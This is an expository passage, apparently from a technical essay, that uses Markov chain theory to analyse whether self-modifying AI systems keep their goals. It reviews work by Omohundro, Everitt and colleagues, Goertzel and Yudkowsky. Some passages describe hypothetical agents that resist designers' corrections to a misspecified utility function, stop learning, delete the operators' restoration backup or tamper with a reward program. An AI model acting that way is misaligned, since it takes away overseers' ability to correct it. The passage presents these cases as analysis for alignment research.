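| 0.4 | 0.502 | null recurrent |
| 1 | 0.505 | transient |

Finkel, Haddad and Ye (2023), in *About Decisiveness of Dynamic Probabilistic Models*, give an exact test for walks whose odds depend on the level. Let ρₖ be the probability of going down from level k divided by the probability of going up. The walk is recurrent if and only if the sum

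1 + ρ₁ + ρ₁ρ₂ + ρ₁ρ₂ρ₃ + ...

is infinite. For c = 1 the sum is 1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 + ... = 3, so the walk is transient. The chance of ever getting from level k to 0 is the part of the sum that starts with ρ₁ρ₂...ρₖ, divided by the whole, which comes to 2/(3k). At level 100, where the walk goes up only half a percentage point more often than a fair coin would make it, the chance of ever seeing level 0 again is 0.67%.

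Positive recurrence alone does not keep a system close to its original design. With c = −1, the walk returns to 0 every 3.5 rewrites on average, but the pull toward 0 is so weak that the stationary probability of level k shrinks only like 1/k², and the average level under the stationary distribution is infinite.

At level 100, an observer needs about 40,000 rewrites to distinguish a probability of 0.505 from 0.5 by two standard errors. At level 1,000, where the probability is 0.5005, the observer needs about four million. Even perfect knowledge of the first million levels would not reveal the system's type, because changing the odds at any finite number of levels does not change the type, as long as the walk can still go both up and down.

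When the bias fades like 1/x, its size as well as its sign can affect the long-run behaviour. *Random walk with barycentric self-interaction* (2010) notes that Lamperti's results make this the critical case among biases that fade like a power of x. If the bias fades more slowly, e.g. like 1/√x, its sign alone determines whether the walk is transient or positive recurrent. If it fades faster, e.g. like 1/x², the walk is null recurrent whatever the sign.

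These results are all stated in numbers of rewrites, but the time between rewrites may shrink. *Impatient random walk* (2017) shows that if c is negative but not below −1/2, short enough times between steps can turn a null recurrent walk into a positive recurrent one. A system could then return to its original design in a finite average clock time, although the average number of rewrites is infinite.

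### Program length

Length is a natural measure of distance for programs. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ bit strings have length n or less. A transient chain visits each of them only finitely often, so after some step the program is always longer than n. Since this holds for every n, the length tends to infinity. Conversely, if the length tends to infinity, no program can recur infinitely often. An irreducible chain of programs is therefore transient exactly when program length tends to infinity. Lo and Wade point out that the same equivalence holds for any quantity that has only finitely many states below each value.

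A self-modifying system that leaves its early designs for good must therefore keep growing. A recurrent system can also exceed every length at some point, but it keeps returning to its earlier designs, so reaching great lengths does not by itself show that a system has left them for good. If the design includes a log that only grows, its total length tends to infinity even if the code stays the same.

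Programs can grow even when no edit is favoured, because there are many more long programs than short ones. Suppose each rewrite removes the last bit of the program, appends a 0 or appends a 1, each with probability 1/3. Two of the three edits lengthen the program, so its length grows by 1/3 of a bit per step on average, and the chain is transient. The chain is positive recurrent only if removal is more likely than the two additions combined, and null recurrent if removal has a probability of exactly 1/2.

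Positive recurrence thus requires something that keeps pulling the system back towards a finite set of designs. One simple mechanism is to restore the original design with a fixed probability ε at every rewrite. Consider a score that is 0 at the original design and 1 at every other. From any other design, the score falls by at least ε on average, whatever the other rewrites do. The system is therefore positive recurrent on the designs it can reach, and its mean return time to the original is at most 1/ε rewrites.

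The pull has to stay strong as the system grows. Suppose each rewrite adds one line to the system, and operators find larger systems harder to restore, so their n-th attempt since the last restoration succeeds with probability only 1/(n + 1). The first return then takes exactly n rewrites with probability 1/(n(n + 1)). These are the same probabilities as in the earlier example, so this system is also null recurrent.

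### Endless improvement and imposed limits

A system that improves forever cannot be recurrent. If each program has a fixed quality and every rewrite increases that quality, no program can occur twice. Since only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, program length must tend to infinity. If programs are limited to n bits, the improvements must stop after fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ rewrites.

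*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) constructs an unending series of self-modifying programs. It uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which states that for every computable transformation f of programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). The paper's f simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of the source code. By the theorem, there is a program that does all this to its own source code. Its output is the next program in the series, which does the same.

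Whether each program is better than the last depends on the parts that evaluate and modify the code. The paper assumes suitable parts for the improving series and states that the architecture alone does not guarantee rising performance. One of its proofs contains an endless series in which a fixed rule replaces a spare section of the program with the next string in a list of all strings, ordered by length. Every version can still rewrite itself and the program gets longer without limit, but it never needs to get better. Transience is therefore necessary for endless improvement, but it is not evidence that a system is improving.

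Zhang and colleagues also prove that a finite series of modifications can turn the initial program into any source code. This is weaker than irreducibility for two reasons. Their proof picks the modifying rule to suit the target, whereas a Markov chain has one fixed transition kernel. The target may also be a program that never rewrites anything again, so no path leads back from it.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, study the effect of imposing a limit. Their agent can change its learning algorithm, its architecture and the family of predictors it learns from, and it makes a change whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. They measure the *capacity* of a family by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. They ask whether the agent keeps a standard guarantee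 of learning theory: for some number of examples, fixed in advance, the agent will probably find a predictor close to the best in its family, whatever the source of the data.

They prove that the guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if a single finite bound limits the capacity of every family the agent can reach. With a bound K and m examples, the excess error is at most of order √(K/m), up to logarithmic factors. Without a bound, the guarantee fails because the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the capacity, so no fixed number is enough. An agent can easily end up without a bound. If its utility includes even a small bonus for capacity, and it can always find a slightly larger family that fits its data, there is always another change it can prove to be an improvement.

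The paper proposes accepting a change only if it passes two tests. The new family must stay below a capacity limit, and the error on separate validation data must fall by a margin large enough to ensure, with high probability, that the true error falls by at least τ. Since the error lies between 0 and 1, the agent can make at most 1/τ such changes, e.g. 100 if τ = 0.01. The argument resembles Foster's, but here the score falls with every accepted change and not just on average, so the changes eventually stop. To keep improving for ever, the agent would need margins that shrink towards zero. In one experiment, the limited agent ended with a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for an agent without the limit.

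A capacity limit is much weaker than a length limit. For example, the rules "answer yes if the number is greater than k", one for each whole number k, form an infinite family with a VC dimension of 1. Infinitely many programs also compute each rule. Bounded capacity therefore leaves infinitely many designs available and does not by itself make a system recurrent. Wang, Dorchen and Jin's proof that the agent can still learn does not establish whether it returns to earlier designs or keeps its goals.

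### Why no general test exists

Foster's criterion requires finding a suitable score, and no algorithm can do this for every system. One reason is Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what programs compute and some programs have it while others lack it. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to show that no algorithm can decide for every possible successor whether its performance reaches a given standard, which agrees with the impossibility result of Moser and colleagues.

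Rice's theorem follows from Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever halt. Turing's result also rules out a general test of long-run behaviour. A self-modifying system can run any program by storing the program's current state in its design and carrying out one step with each rewrite. Suppose the system returns to its original design once the program halts, and otherwise never does. Then no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system will return.

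*On Deciding Stability of Constrained Homogeneous Random Walks and Queueing Systems* (Gamarnik, 2002) shows that even very simple rewriting rules can cause this trouble. The state is a list of d non-negative whole numbers. Each step changes each number by at most 1, and the probabilities depend only on which of the numbers are zero, so a finite table describes the whole process. Gamarnik proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such table and starting state, whether the walk is stable, which for these walks means positive recurrent. This is true even if the walk is deterministic.

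Gamarnik's proof makes the walk simulate a *counter machine*, which has a finite set of instructions and two counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it halts. The walk's list has one number for each instruction, with a 1 marking the current instruction, and two more numbers for the counters. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether the walk is stable. If the walk turned out to be unstable, the machine would never halt, because halting would make the walk stand still. If the walk turned out to be stable, the counters would stay below some bound, so the machine would eventually halt or repeat an earlier configuration, and one could run it to see which. The algorithm would therefore let one decide whether any counter machine halts, which is impossible.

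No general test can tell whether even the up-and-down walk is recurrent or transient if its odds can be the output of an arbitrary program. For example, let the walk go up from level k with probability 0.5 if a certain computation is still running after k steps, and with probability 0.6 if it has ended by then. One can calculate the odds at any level, but the walk is recurrent if the computation never ends and transient if it does. One cannot tell which from a record of the walk at low levels. Finkel and colleagues prove a related result for a single counter whose moves have arbitrary computable weights. They show that no algorithm can decide a property that is equivalent to the recurrence of a slightly modified chain.

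Some questions about a system's long-run behaviour remain undecidable even after positive recurrence has been proved. Gamarnik's follow-up paper considers walks that come with a score satisfying Foster's criterion, and proves that no algorithm can decide whether the stationary probability of a given state is at most a given fraction. In one version of the construction, the mean return time is exactly 4 if a machine embedded in the walk never halts, and 4 − 2¹⁻ᵀ if it halts after T steps. The stationary probability can still be approximated to any fixed accuracy, which is enough for most purposes.

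### Systems for which a test exists

These results rule out a single test for all systems, but tests for restricted classes are still possible. For finite chains, one can compute in polynomial time the probability of reaching any set of states. Mathematicians have completely classified Gamarnik's walks when the list has at most four numbers. For a single counter whose weights are polynomials in its value, Finkel and colleagues give an algorithm that works under mild conditions. *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) reports that one can approximate the probability of reaching a given state to any desired accuracy for programs whose only unlimited memory is a stack, where they can read and change only the top item.

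A broader class is the *decisive* chains. A chain is decisive for a target set if, with probability 1, it either reaches the target or enters a state from which the target is unreachable. One can then estimate the probability of reaching the target by following all possible paths step by step. The total probability of the paths that have reached the target is a lower bound, and 1 minus the total probability of the paths that can no longer reach it is an upper bound. If the chain is decisive, the two bounds converge as the number of steps grows.

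*Decisive Markov Chains* (2007) shows that a chain is decisive if it has a finite attractor, i.e. a finite set of states that it reaches with probability 1 from every state. Several models of programs have one, including models of programs that exchange messages over unreliable channels. If each waiting message has a fixed probability of being lost, long queues tend to lose more messages than short ones, so the system keeps returning to a finite set of states.

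The up-and-down walk shows what happens without such a pull. If the walk starts at level 1 and the target is 0, the upper bound is always 1, because the walk can reach 0 from every level. With p = 0.4 the lower bound rises towards 1, so the method gives the right answer to any accuracy. With p = 0.6 the lower bound rises towards the correct probability, 2/3, but the method cannot confirm this because the upper bound stays at 1.

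## What does each long-run behaviour imply about goals?

A chain's type describes how often the system returns to a particular design. Many designs can share a goal, so a system that never repeats a design may still keep its goal, while one that keeps returning to its original design forever may pursue a different goal in between. We therefore need a rule linking designs to goals before we can conclude anything about goals.

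### The goal map and five claims

The *goal map* g assigns to each design x the goal g(x) that it pursues. After n rewrites, the system has design Xₙ and goal g(Xₙ). *Goal drift* is any change in this goal over successive rewrites.

What a long-run behaviour implies about goals depends on how finely the map distinguishes them. If every difference in a numerical utility function counts as a different goal, almost any edit to that function is goal drift. A coarser map might record only whether the system obeys an order to shut down. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) gives an example with program structure in place of goals. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program, and in one representative run of 300 steps it mostly alternated between two versions. When the programs were compared only by their skeletons, a coarser description, nearly all cycles under two of the four prompts consisted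 of a single skeleton repeating. The same run can therefore appear to keep changing under the finer description and to stay the same under the coarser one.

If a program's goal is defined by what the program does, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine the goal of every program. The results below hold for any goal map, including uncomputable ones.

The statement that a system's goal will last can mean at least five things:

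- The system never changes its goal.
- It may lose its original goal but always returns to it.
- It pursues the original goal for a fixed share of the time in the long run.
- It eventually settles on some goal and keeps it.
- It eventually settles on its original goal.

A system that never changes its goal satisfies all five, but one that eventually settles on some goal may satisfy none of the other four. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example of Izquierdo and colleagues, the two learning programs always settle on one way of playing, but from the same start they sometimes settle on cooperation and sometimes on defection.

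In the table, the first three types are irreducible chains in which at least two goals occur. The last column describes a system that starts in a closed set of designs, all with the original goal.

| Claim | Positive recurrent | Null recurrent | Transient | Closed set with the original goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its goal | no | no | possible, but not certain | yes |
| Always returns to the original goal | yes | yes | depends on the goal map | yes, since it never leaves |
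| Pursues the original goal for a fixed share of the time | yes | depends on the goal map | depends on the goal map | yes, all of the time |
| Settles on some goal | no | no | depends on the goal map | yes |
| Settles on the original goal | no | no | depends on the goal map | yes |

### Recurrent chains lose every goal infinitely often

Suppose design x has goal A and design y has a different goal, B. An irreducible recurrent chain visits both designs infinitely often with probability 1. The system has to give up A each time it goes from x to y, so it gives up A infinitely often. The same argument applies to every goal that any design has. Recurrence therefore supports the claim that a goal comes back, but rules out its lasting for ever.

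The losses can still be rare and short. Suppose the system follows the up-and-down walk with p = 0.4 and keeps its original goal as long as it has fewer than ten changes. The stationary probability of level 10 or higher is (2/3)¹⁰, so the system pursues its original goal about 98.3% of the time. It loses the goal when it moves up from level 9, which happens in 0.4 π(9) of rewrites, or about one in 288. It then takes five rewrites on average to return to level 9.

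Whether 98.3% is good enough depends on what the system does during those five rewrites. The return also depends on the chain being irreducible. If operators restore the original design from a backup that a design with the wrong goal can delete, there may be no way back to the original after a deletion. The chain is then not irreducible, and a model fitted to the rewrites before the deletion would wrongly predict a return.

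### A share of time that never settles

In a positive recurrent chain, the share of time under goal A tends to the sum of the stationary probabilities of all designs with that goal. A null recurrent chain has no stationary probabilities, and if only finitely many of its designs have goal A, the share tends to zero. If infinitely many designs have goal A and infinitely many have goal B, the share may or may not have a limit. In the balanced up-and-down walk, for example, if the goal is A when the number of changes is even and B when it is odd, each goal gets half of the time in the long run because the goal switches at almost every rewrite.

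The outcome is very different if designs with the same goal lie close together. Consider a walk on the integers that moves up or down by one with equal probability. Designs at 0 or below have goal A, and designs above 0 have goal B. The walk is irreducible and null recurrent, so the system returns to each goal infinitely often. By symmetry, one might expect it to spend about half its time on each.

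In fact, an even split is the least likely outcome. The *arcsine law* states that in a long run, the probability that the share of time under A is at most s is approximately

(2/π) arcsin √s.

For s = 0.1, this probability is 0.205. By symmetry, the share is above 90% equally often, so it is below 10% or above 90% in about 41% of runs. It is between 40% and 60% in only about 13% of runs, about as often as it is below 1% or above 99%.

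Longer runs don't help, because the formula does not depend on the length of the run. The walk takes infinite time on average to return to 0, so a single stay on one side can last longer than the whole run before it. In an endless run, the share under A rises above 99% and falls below 1% infinitely often. The average over many runs is one half, but we can infer very little from this about any one system.

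A second arcsine law gives the same distribution for the time of the last visit to 0, so the probability that this visit falls in the first half of a long run is one half. In about half of all runs of a million rewrites, the goal does not change during the last 500,000. Someone who looked only at those rewrites could easily conclude that the system had settled on a goal, although the goal is certain to change again.

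### Permanent goals in designs that never return

For a transient chain, knowing the type says almost nothing about goals. The up-and-down walk with p = 0.6 shows this with three different goal maps:

- If the original goal belongs to levels 0 to 9 and another goal to all higher levels, the system eventually loses the original goal for good.
- If the original goal belongs to even levels and another to odd levels, the system switches between them for ever and spends half of its time on each.
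- If the original goal belongs to every level except 0, the system may lose it for a while, but eventually settles on it.

The chain is the same in all three cases, and every design is transient.

A goal is certain to be permanent if the system starts in a closed set of designs that all have it, even if every design in the set is transient. In the tree of programs that Harris describes, no program ever occurs twice, but the goal would still last for ever if every program passed it on to every possible successor. If the system can reach even one design that lacks the goal, permanence is not certain.

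It may still be likely. Let h(x) be the probability that a system starting at design x keeps goal A for ever, along a single line of successors. (If a system makes copies of itself, some may keep the goal while others lose it.) If x does not have goal A, then h(x) = 0. If it does, the system makes one rewrite and then has to keep the goal from wherever it lands, so

h(x) = Σ_y P(x, y) h(y).

A function that equals its own average after one step is called *harmonic*. The equation always has the solution h = 0, and it may have many others. The correct one is the largest solution that never exceeds 1. Giving every design with goal A the value 1 and applying the equation n times yields the probability of keeping the goal for n rewrites. As n grows, this probability falls towards the correct h, and it never drops below any other such solution.

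For example, suppose that a system has k safeguards for its goal. Each rewrite adds a safeguard with probability 0.6 or removes one with probability 0.4, and the system loses its goal when none is left. This is the walk with p = 0.6 again, and its probability of ever reaching 0 from level k is (2/3)ᵏ. The probability of keeping the goal for ever is therefore

h(k) = 1 − (2/3)ᵏ,

or 33% with one safeguard, 70% with three and 98.3% with ten. If adding a safeguard is no more likely than removing one, the probability is zero, however many safeguards the system starts with.

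In this example, no closed set of designs keeps the goal, because some series of rewrites can always remove every safeguard. The goal can still last because safeguards tend to accumulate, and the risk of losing the goal shrinks fast enough for the total risk to stay below 1. More generally, in almost every run in which the goal lasts for ever, h at the current design tends to 1. A system therefore cannot keep its goal for ever if it returns again and again to a design with a 10% chance of eventually losing it.

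We cannot always tell whether a design's goal is certain to last, even if we know all of the design's code. Turing's result on halting rules out a general test for this or for whether a system will return to its original design.

### Why the record of goals is not enough

The sequence of goals need not be a Markov chain, even if the sequence of designs is one. We therefore can't always ignore the designs and use a much simpler model of the goals alone, which for two goals would need only the probabilities of switching from A to B and back.

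Suppose that half of the systems with goal A have a robust design, which loses the goal with probability 0.1% at each rewrite, and the other half have a fragile design, which loses it with probability 10%. Neither design turns into the other. For a system picked at random, the chance of losing the goal at the first rewrite is about 5%. If the goal has survived 50 rewrites, the system is almost certainly robust, and the chance of losing the goal at the next rewrite is about 0.15%. The current goal is A in both cases, so a system's history helps predict whether it will keep its goal, even when the current goal is known.

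The goals form a Markov chain for every starting design only if any two designs with the same goal have the same total probability of moving to each other goal. Mathematicians call a chain of designs with this property *lumpable*. If there are finitely many goals, the theory of finite chains then applies to them, even if the designs are transient. For example, if every design with goal A switches to B with probability 1%, and every design with goal B switches back with probability 3%, the system pursues A 75% of the time in the long run, whether or not its programs grow without limit.

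The walk with goals on either side of 0 is not lumpable, because only a design next to the boundary can change its goal at the next rewrite. Treating it as lumpable would hide its most important property, that the share of time under each goal never settles down. A two-state chain with a positive chance of switching each way always has a stationary distribution, so an observer who estimated the two switching probabilities from a long record would wrongly predict that the share settles down.

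The two-state model in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* also depends on lumpability. With a 0.10 chance of correcting a wrong answer and a 0.05 chance of spoiling a right one, the long-run share of correct answers is two thirds. This assumes that all wrong answers are equally easy to correct. Suppose instead that half of the wrong answers at the start are slips, which the next revision corrects with probability 0.19, and half are misconceptions, which it corrects with probability 0.01. The average chance of correction at the start is still 0.10. If a right answer turns into a slip with probability 0.04 and into a misconception with probability 0.01, the chance of spoiling it is still 0.05. But the misconceptions build up, and the long-run share of correct answers is only about 45%.

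A measured rate of goal change can mislead in the same way, because it is an average over the designs that occurred during the measurement. Later rewrites may produce a different mix of designs.

### Would a rational agent keep its goal?

Steve Omohundro, an early writer on the behaviour of advanced AI, argued that almost any sufficiently capable system will protect its goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasons that an agent best maximises its utility by maximising that utility and not some other one. His example is an agent that loves books. If it acquired the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it had wanted before, so it has a strong reason to avoid the change.

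In terms of Markov chains, this is an argument that designs with a given goal form a closed set, because every rewrite the system would choose preserves the goal. It doesn't show that a system would regain a goal it had lost. The system can grow without limit while staying in the set, but the set is not closed if even one transition out of it is possible.

Omohundro lists three exceptions to the rule that systems preserve their goals. A utility function may refer to itself, e.g. by rewarding the time during which the stored utility function has the value zero. A system may delete part of a large utility function to save memory if it doesn't expect to need that part. It may also adopt a costly desire for revenge and reveal it to others to deter attacks. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds cases in which refusing to change goals would be worse for the current goal. A very poor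 system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of the old ones if it would otherwise be destroyed.

Both works treat these situations as rare, but a claim about all future rewrites depends on whether such situations keep occurring. If a system faces such an offer with some fixed probability at every rewrite and sometimes accepts it, it will eventually change its goal.

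The argument also applies only once a system has a well-defined utility function. *AI prediction case study 5* identifies a key assumption that AI systems will seek to re-express their goals in this form. The usual reason is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, by which other agents can exploit a system whose decisions do not maximise any expected utility. Omohundro accepts that designers may at first bury the goals in a complicated algorithm, but he expects the system to clarify them, which would itself be a rewrite. The theorem gives a reason to adopt some utility function, but it does not ensure that this function matches what the designers intended.

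#### The theorem of Everitt and colleagues

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns Omohundro's argument into a theorem and identifies the conditions under which the argument fails. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and the policy (its complete rule for choosing actions) that it will use at the next step. In a second version, it chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. It can choose any policy or utility function. The agent discounts future utility by a factor γ < 1 per step.

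Everything depends on how the agent evaluates the future. The paper compares three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. Its best choice is to adopt a utility function that gives every outcome the maximum score.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will make all future decisions. It is indifferent between harmless and disastrous changes to its policy, so it may damage itself by accident.
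- A *realistic* agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts that its future policy will make the future decisions.

In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface for a reward. A bug lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. A hedonistic agent would send the command. A realistic agent would not, because it foresees that its successor would no longer try to win.

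By the main theorem, if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal for its original utility function, then every later policy is also optimal for that function, whatever the agent observes. To prove this, suppose that the current policy is optimal but picks a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a positive probability, this choice has a strictly lower expected utility than keeping the original policy. The current policy would then not be optimal, a contradiction. An optimal policy therefore chooses only optimal successors, and the same holds at every later step. If the state includes the agent's history of actions and observations, the states with optimal policies form the closed set required for Omohundro's argument.

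The theorem assumes that beliefs and utilities depend only on actions and events in the world, not on the record of self-modifications. Omohundro's exceptions fall outside this assumption. A utility function that refers to itself violates it directly. Deterrence, bribes and threats violate it too, because other people respond to the change in the agent's goals. The memory exception depends on a storage cost that the model omits. The theorem also requires the agent to know which of its actions will modify it, and Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this requirement an important next step.

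The theorem guarantees only that the agent's behaviour stays optimal on the histories that actually occur. The agent may replace its code, or even its stored utility function, as long as it keeps choosing equally good actions. It may also adopt a policy that would behave badly in situations that should never arise. The goal is therefore permanent if the goal map defines it as optimal behaviour on the agent's actual path, but perhaps not if the map defines it as the exact contents of a file. The theorem also does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that sends the reward.

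A closed set preserves a bad goal as well as a good one. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers specified the original utility function incorrectly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent that is supposed to learn its values over time by changing its utility function will have a reason to stop learning. It may also rewrite itself to explore less, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

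#### Small mistakes and long delays

The theorem requires perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best expected utility by a small amount ε. If a self-modification causes a loss of δ at step t, the agent's initial evaluation counts it as only γᵗ⁻¹δ. A loss is compatible with near-perfect optimisation as long as this discounted amount is at most ε. The later loss can therefore be as large as

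ε/γᵗ⁻¹,

until it reaches the most that the agent could ever achieve, 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent starts within 0.01 of a maximum of 100, and the bound allows it to lose all 100 by step 918. With γ = 0.9 and the same ε, the maximum is 10, and the bound allows a total loss by step 67. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent whose loss is within a factor γ of the bound, so the bound can't be tightened much.

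The loss from errors in the agent's knowledge stays bounded instead of growing in this way. If a perfect optimiser's utility function is off by at most ε per step, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) at any time, which is 2 out of 100 in the first example. The agent reliably preserves its slightly wrong utility function. The paper proves similar fixed bounds for wrong beliefs about the world and for excessive discounting.

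These worst cases, which assume no human correction, show that the set of nearly optimal designs need not be closed under self-modification, so a guarantee about the first design can become useless for its distant successors. They come without probabilities, so they do not show that a typical agent would deteriorate exponentially.

#### The timing objection

Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal while it has that goal. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day and stops on the second. By then she no longer wants a blue wall, so on this view she has made no mistake.

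A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and pressing the button is necessary to get one. The author answered that he claims only that it would not be irrational for AI systems to abandon their goals, not that they will. He accepts that there may be other reasons to expect a system to preserve its goals.

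The critic's objection seems right for an agent whose current goal is about the future state of the world, since such an agent is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense. But no theorem about rationality implies that an AI system must have such a goal. Whether goal-keeping designs form a closed set depends on how the system is designed to evaluate its future.

### Goertzel's metagoals

A system might also keep its goals stable by treating stability as a further goal. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) doubts that fixed code or external guardrails would constrain a system at or beyond human level. He proposes instead giving it a *metagoal*, a goal about how its other goals may change.

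Let Gₖ be the system's goal after k periods, and let d measure the distance between two goals. The basic metagoal requires each change to be smaller than the last by a factor c < 1:

d(Gₖ₊₁, Gₖ) ≤ c · d(Gₖ, Gₖ₋₁).

If the first change has size D, the later ones are at most cD, c²D and so on. The total movement is therefore at most

D(1 + c + c² + ...) = D/(1 − c).

If the first change is one unit and c = 0.9, the goal can move at most 10 units in total. If any two different goals are at least 0.01 units apart, the goal must stop changing after 44 further periods, because 0.9⁴⁴ is less than 0.01.

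This supports the claim that the system settles on some goal, but not that it settles on the original one. If all the changes go in the same direction, the goal ends up close to 10 units from where it started. The metagoal also places no limit on D, so a system could replace its goal completely in the first period and then satisfy it perfectly. With c = 0.9, keeping the goal within one unit of the original would require limiting the first change to 0.1 units.

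The measure of distance matters as well. Suppose the goals are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the distance from goal n to goal n + 1 is 0.9ⁿ. A system that moves to the next goal in every period satisfies the metagoal, and its total movement stays below 10 units, but it never settles on any goal. The theorem behind the metagoal excludes this case because it applies only to *complete* spaces, in which every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space.

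#### Contraction on average

Goertzel expects random influences to prevent the changes from shrinking at every step, so he requires contraction only on average. If each change is on average at most c times the last, and nothing else disturbs the system, the expected total movement is still at most D/(1 − c). The goal therefore converges with probability 1, but the distance it moves no longer has a firm limit. In the example, where the expected total is at most 10 units, the probability of moving more than 100 units could be up to 10%.

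The result is much weaker if new disturbances keep arriving. If the next change is on average at most 0.9 times the last one plus 0.01, the average size of a change falls to 0.1 or less, but not necessarily to zero. Goertzel describes such a state as a low level of tremor around an equilibrium. But limiting the size of each change does not pull the goal back towards any one place. If every change has size 0.1 and a random direction, the goal is typically about 100 units from the original after a million periods. Such a process can be null recurrent or transient. A stable equilibrium also needs a tendency to return, like the one Foster's criterion requires.

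Goertzel goes further and argues that the metagoal makes the whole system contractive. His operator F turns the probability distribution over the system's states in one period into the distribution in a later one. If the states form a Markov chain, a fixed point of F is a stationary distribution for steps of that length. He argues that F brings any two distributions closer together on average, and that the system therefore converges to the same fixed point wherever it starts.

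If F converged to a single equilibrium from every start, a system that started with a good goal and one that started with a bad goal would end up with the same distribution over goals. This would undermine the preservation of the original goal. The metagoal does not imply such convergence, because two systems that have different goals and never change them both meet the condition above but do not get any closer to each other.

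Goertzel presents this part as a heuristic argument and lists seven ways it could fail, including a metagoal that gets too little of the system's effort, rare but extreme events, an unsuitable measure of distance, and side processes that gradually weaken the metagoal. He also considers systems that can themselves change the metagoal and the measure of distance. To handle the changing measure, he introduces a second, fixed measure that the system never uses, and assumes without proof that the changes also shrink under this measure.

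#### Moderated goal evolution

The paper's other aim is to let goals evolve at a limited pace. One version lets a goal change by at most k units per period. This prevents sudden jumps, but after n periods the goal may have moved by up to kn units, so even slow change can eventually replace it completely.

For this version, Goertzel relies on Schauder's theorem, by which a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. *Compact* means roughly that finitely many members of the set are enough to approximate all the others. He justifies assuming compactness by pointing to limits on the system's hardware over a given period. Without such limits, the distribution over designs could keep moving towards ever larger programs, as in Van Roy's overloaded queue, and there might be no fixed point. Even when the theorem applies, there may be several fixed points, and it does not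 guarantee that the system approaches any of them. Goertzel argues that the system's search for stable modifications would lead it to one, but he says this is not a strict proof. The fixed-point theorems are standard, but he only sketches his arguments that a self-modifying system would satisfy their conditions.

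## Does a small chance of error at every rewrite mean that the goal is eventually lost?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that a self-modifying AI system is almost certain to lose its goal over a billion modifications if each one carries even a small independent chance of corrupting it. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), which presents his research with Marcello Herreshoff, he accepts some risk but asks that no significant part of the total arise independently at each self-modification.

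The system is certain to lose its goal eventually if the *hazard* stays constant, but it may keep the goal forever if the hazard shrinks fast enough. The hazard is the probability that the system loses its goal at a given rewrite, if it has kept the goal until then.

### When a goal can last for ever

Let hₜ be the hazard at rewrite t. The probability that the system keeps its goal for n rewrites is

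S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)...(1 − hₙ).

This formula holds even if the failures are not independent, because each hazard is conditional on the goal having survived so far. If the designs form a Markov chain, hₜ is an average over the designs that a system with a surviving goal may have by then.

As n grows, S(n) tends to a positive number if and only if no hazard equals 1 and the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + ... is finite. Since 1 − h is never more than e⁻ʰ, S(n) is at most exp(−(h₁ + ... + hₙ)), which tends to zero if the sum grows without bound. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some rewrite T add up to less than 1/2. The chance of losing the goal after T is at most this sum, so a system that still has its goal after rewrite T keeps it for ever with probability at least 1/2. The chance of still having the goal after rewrite T is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers.

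The table gives the probability that the goal survives under four assumptions about the hazard.

| Hazard at rewrite t | 1,000 rewrites | 1 million | 1 billion | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹, constant | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% | 0 |
| 0.1/t | 47% | 24% | 12% | 0 |
| 0.1/t² | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001, ... | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% |

With a constant hazard of one in a billion per rewrite, the system has a 37% chance of keeping its goal for a billion rewrites, so failure is not yet near-certain. The chance falls to 0.005% if the hazard is ten times higher and rises to 90% if it is ten times lower.

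In the last row, the hazards add up to 0.0111..., so the total chance of ever losing the goal is below 1.2%. In the second row, the hazard tends to zero, but too slowly to prevent eventual loss. The sum of c/t over the first n rewrites is roughly c times the natural logarithm of n, so the probability that the goal survives falls like n⁻ᶜ. For c = 0.1, each thousandfold increase in the number of rewrites halves this probability.

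The system from the previous section that gains safeguards more often than it loses them has a hazard with a finite sum. Systems that still have their goal after many rewrites tend to have many safeguards, so their hazard keeps falling. If instead every design that has the goal loses it with probability at least ε at each rewrite, for some fixed ε > 0, the sum is infinite and the goal cannot last for ever.

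### Proofs instead of tests

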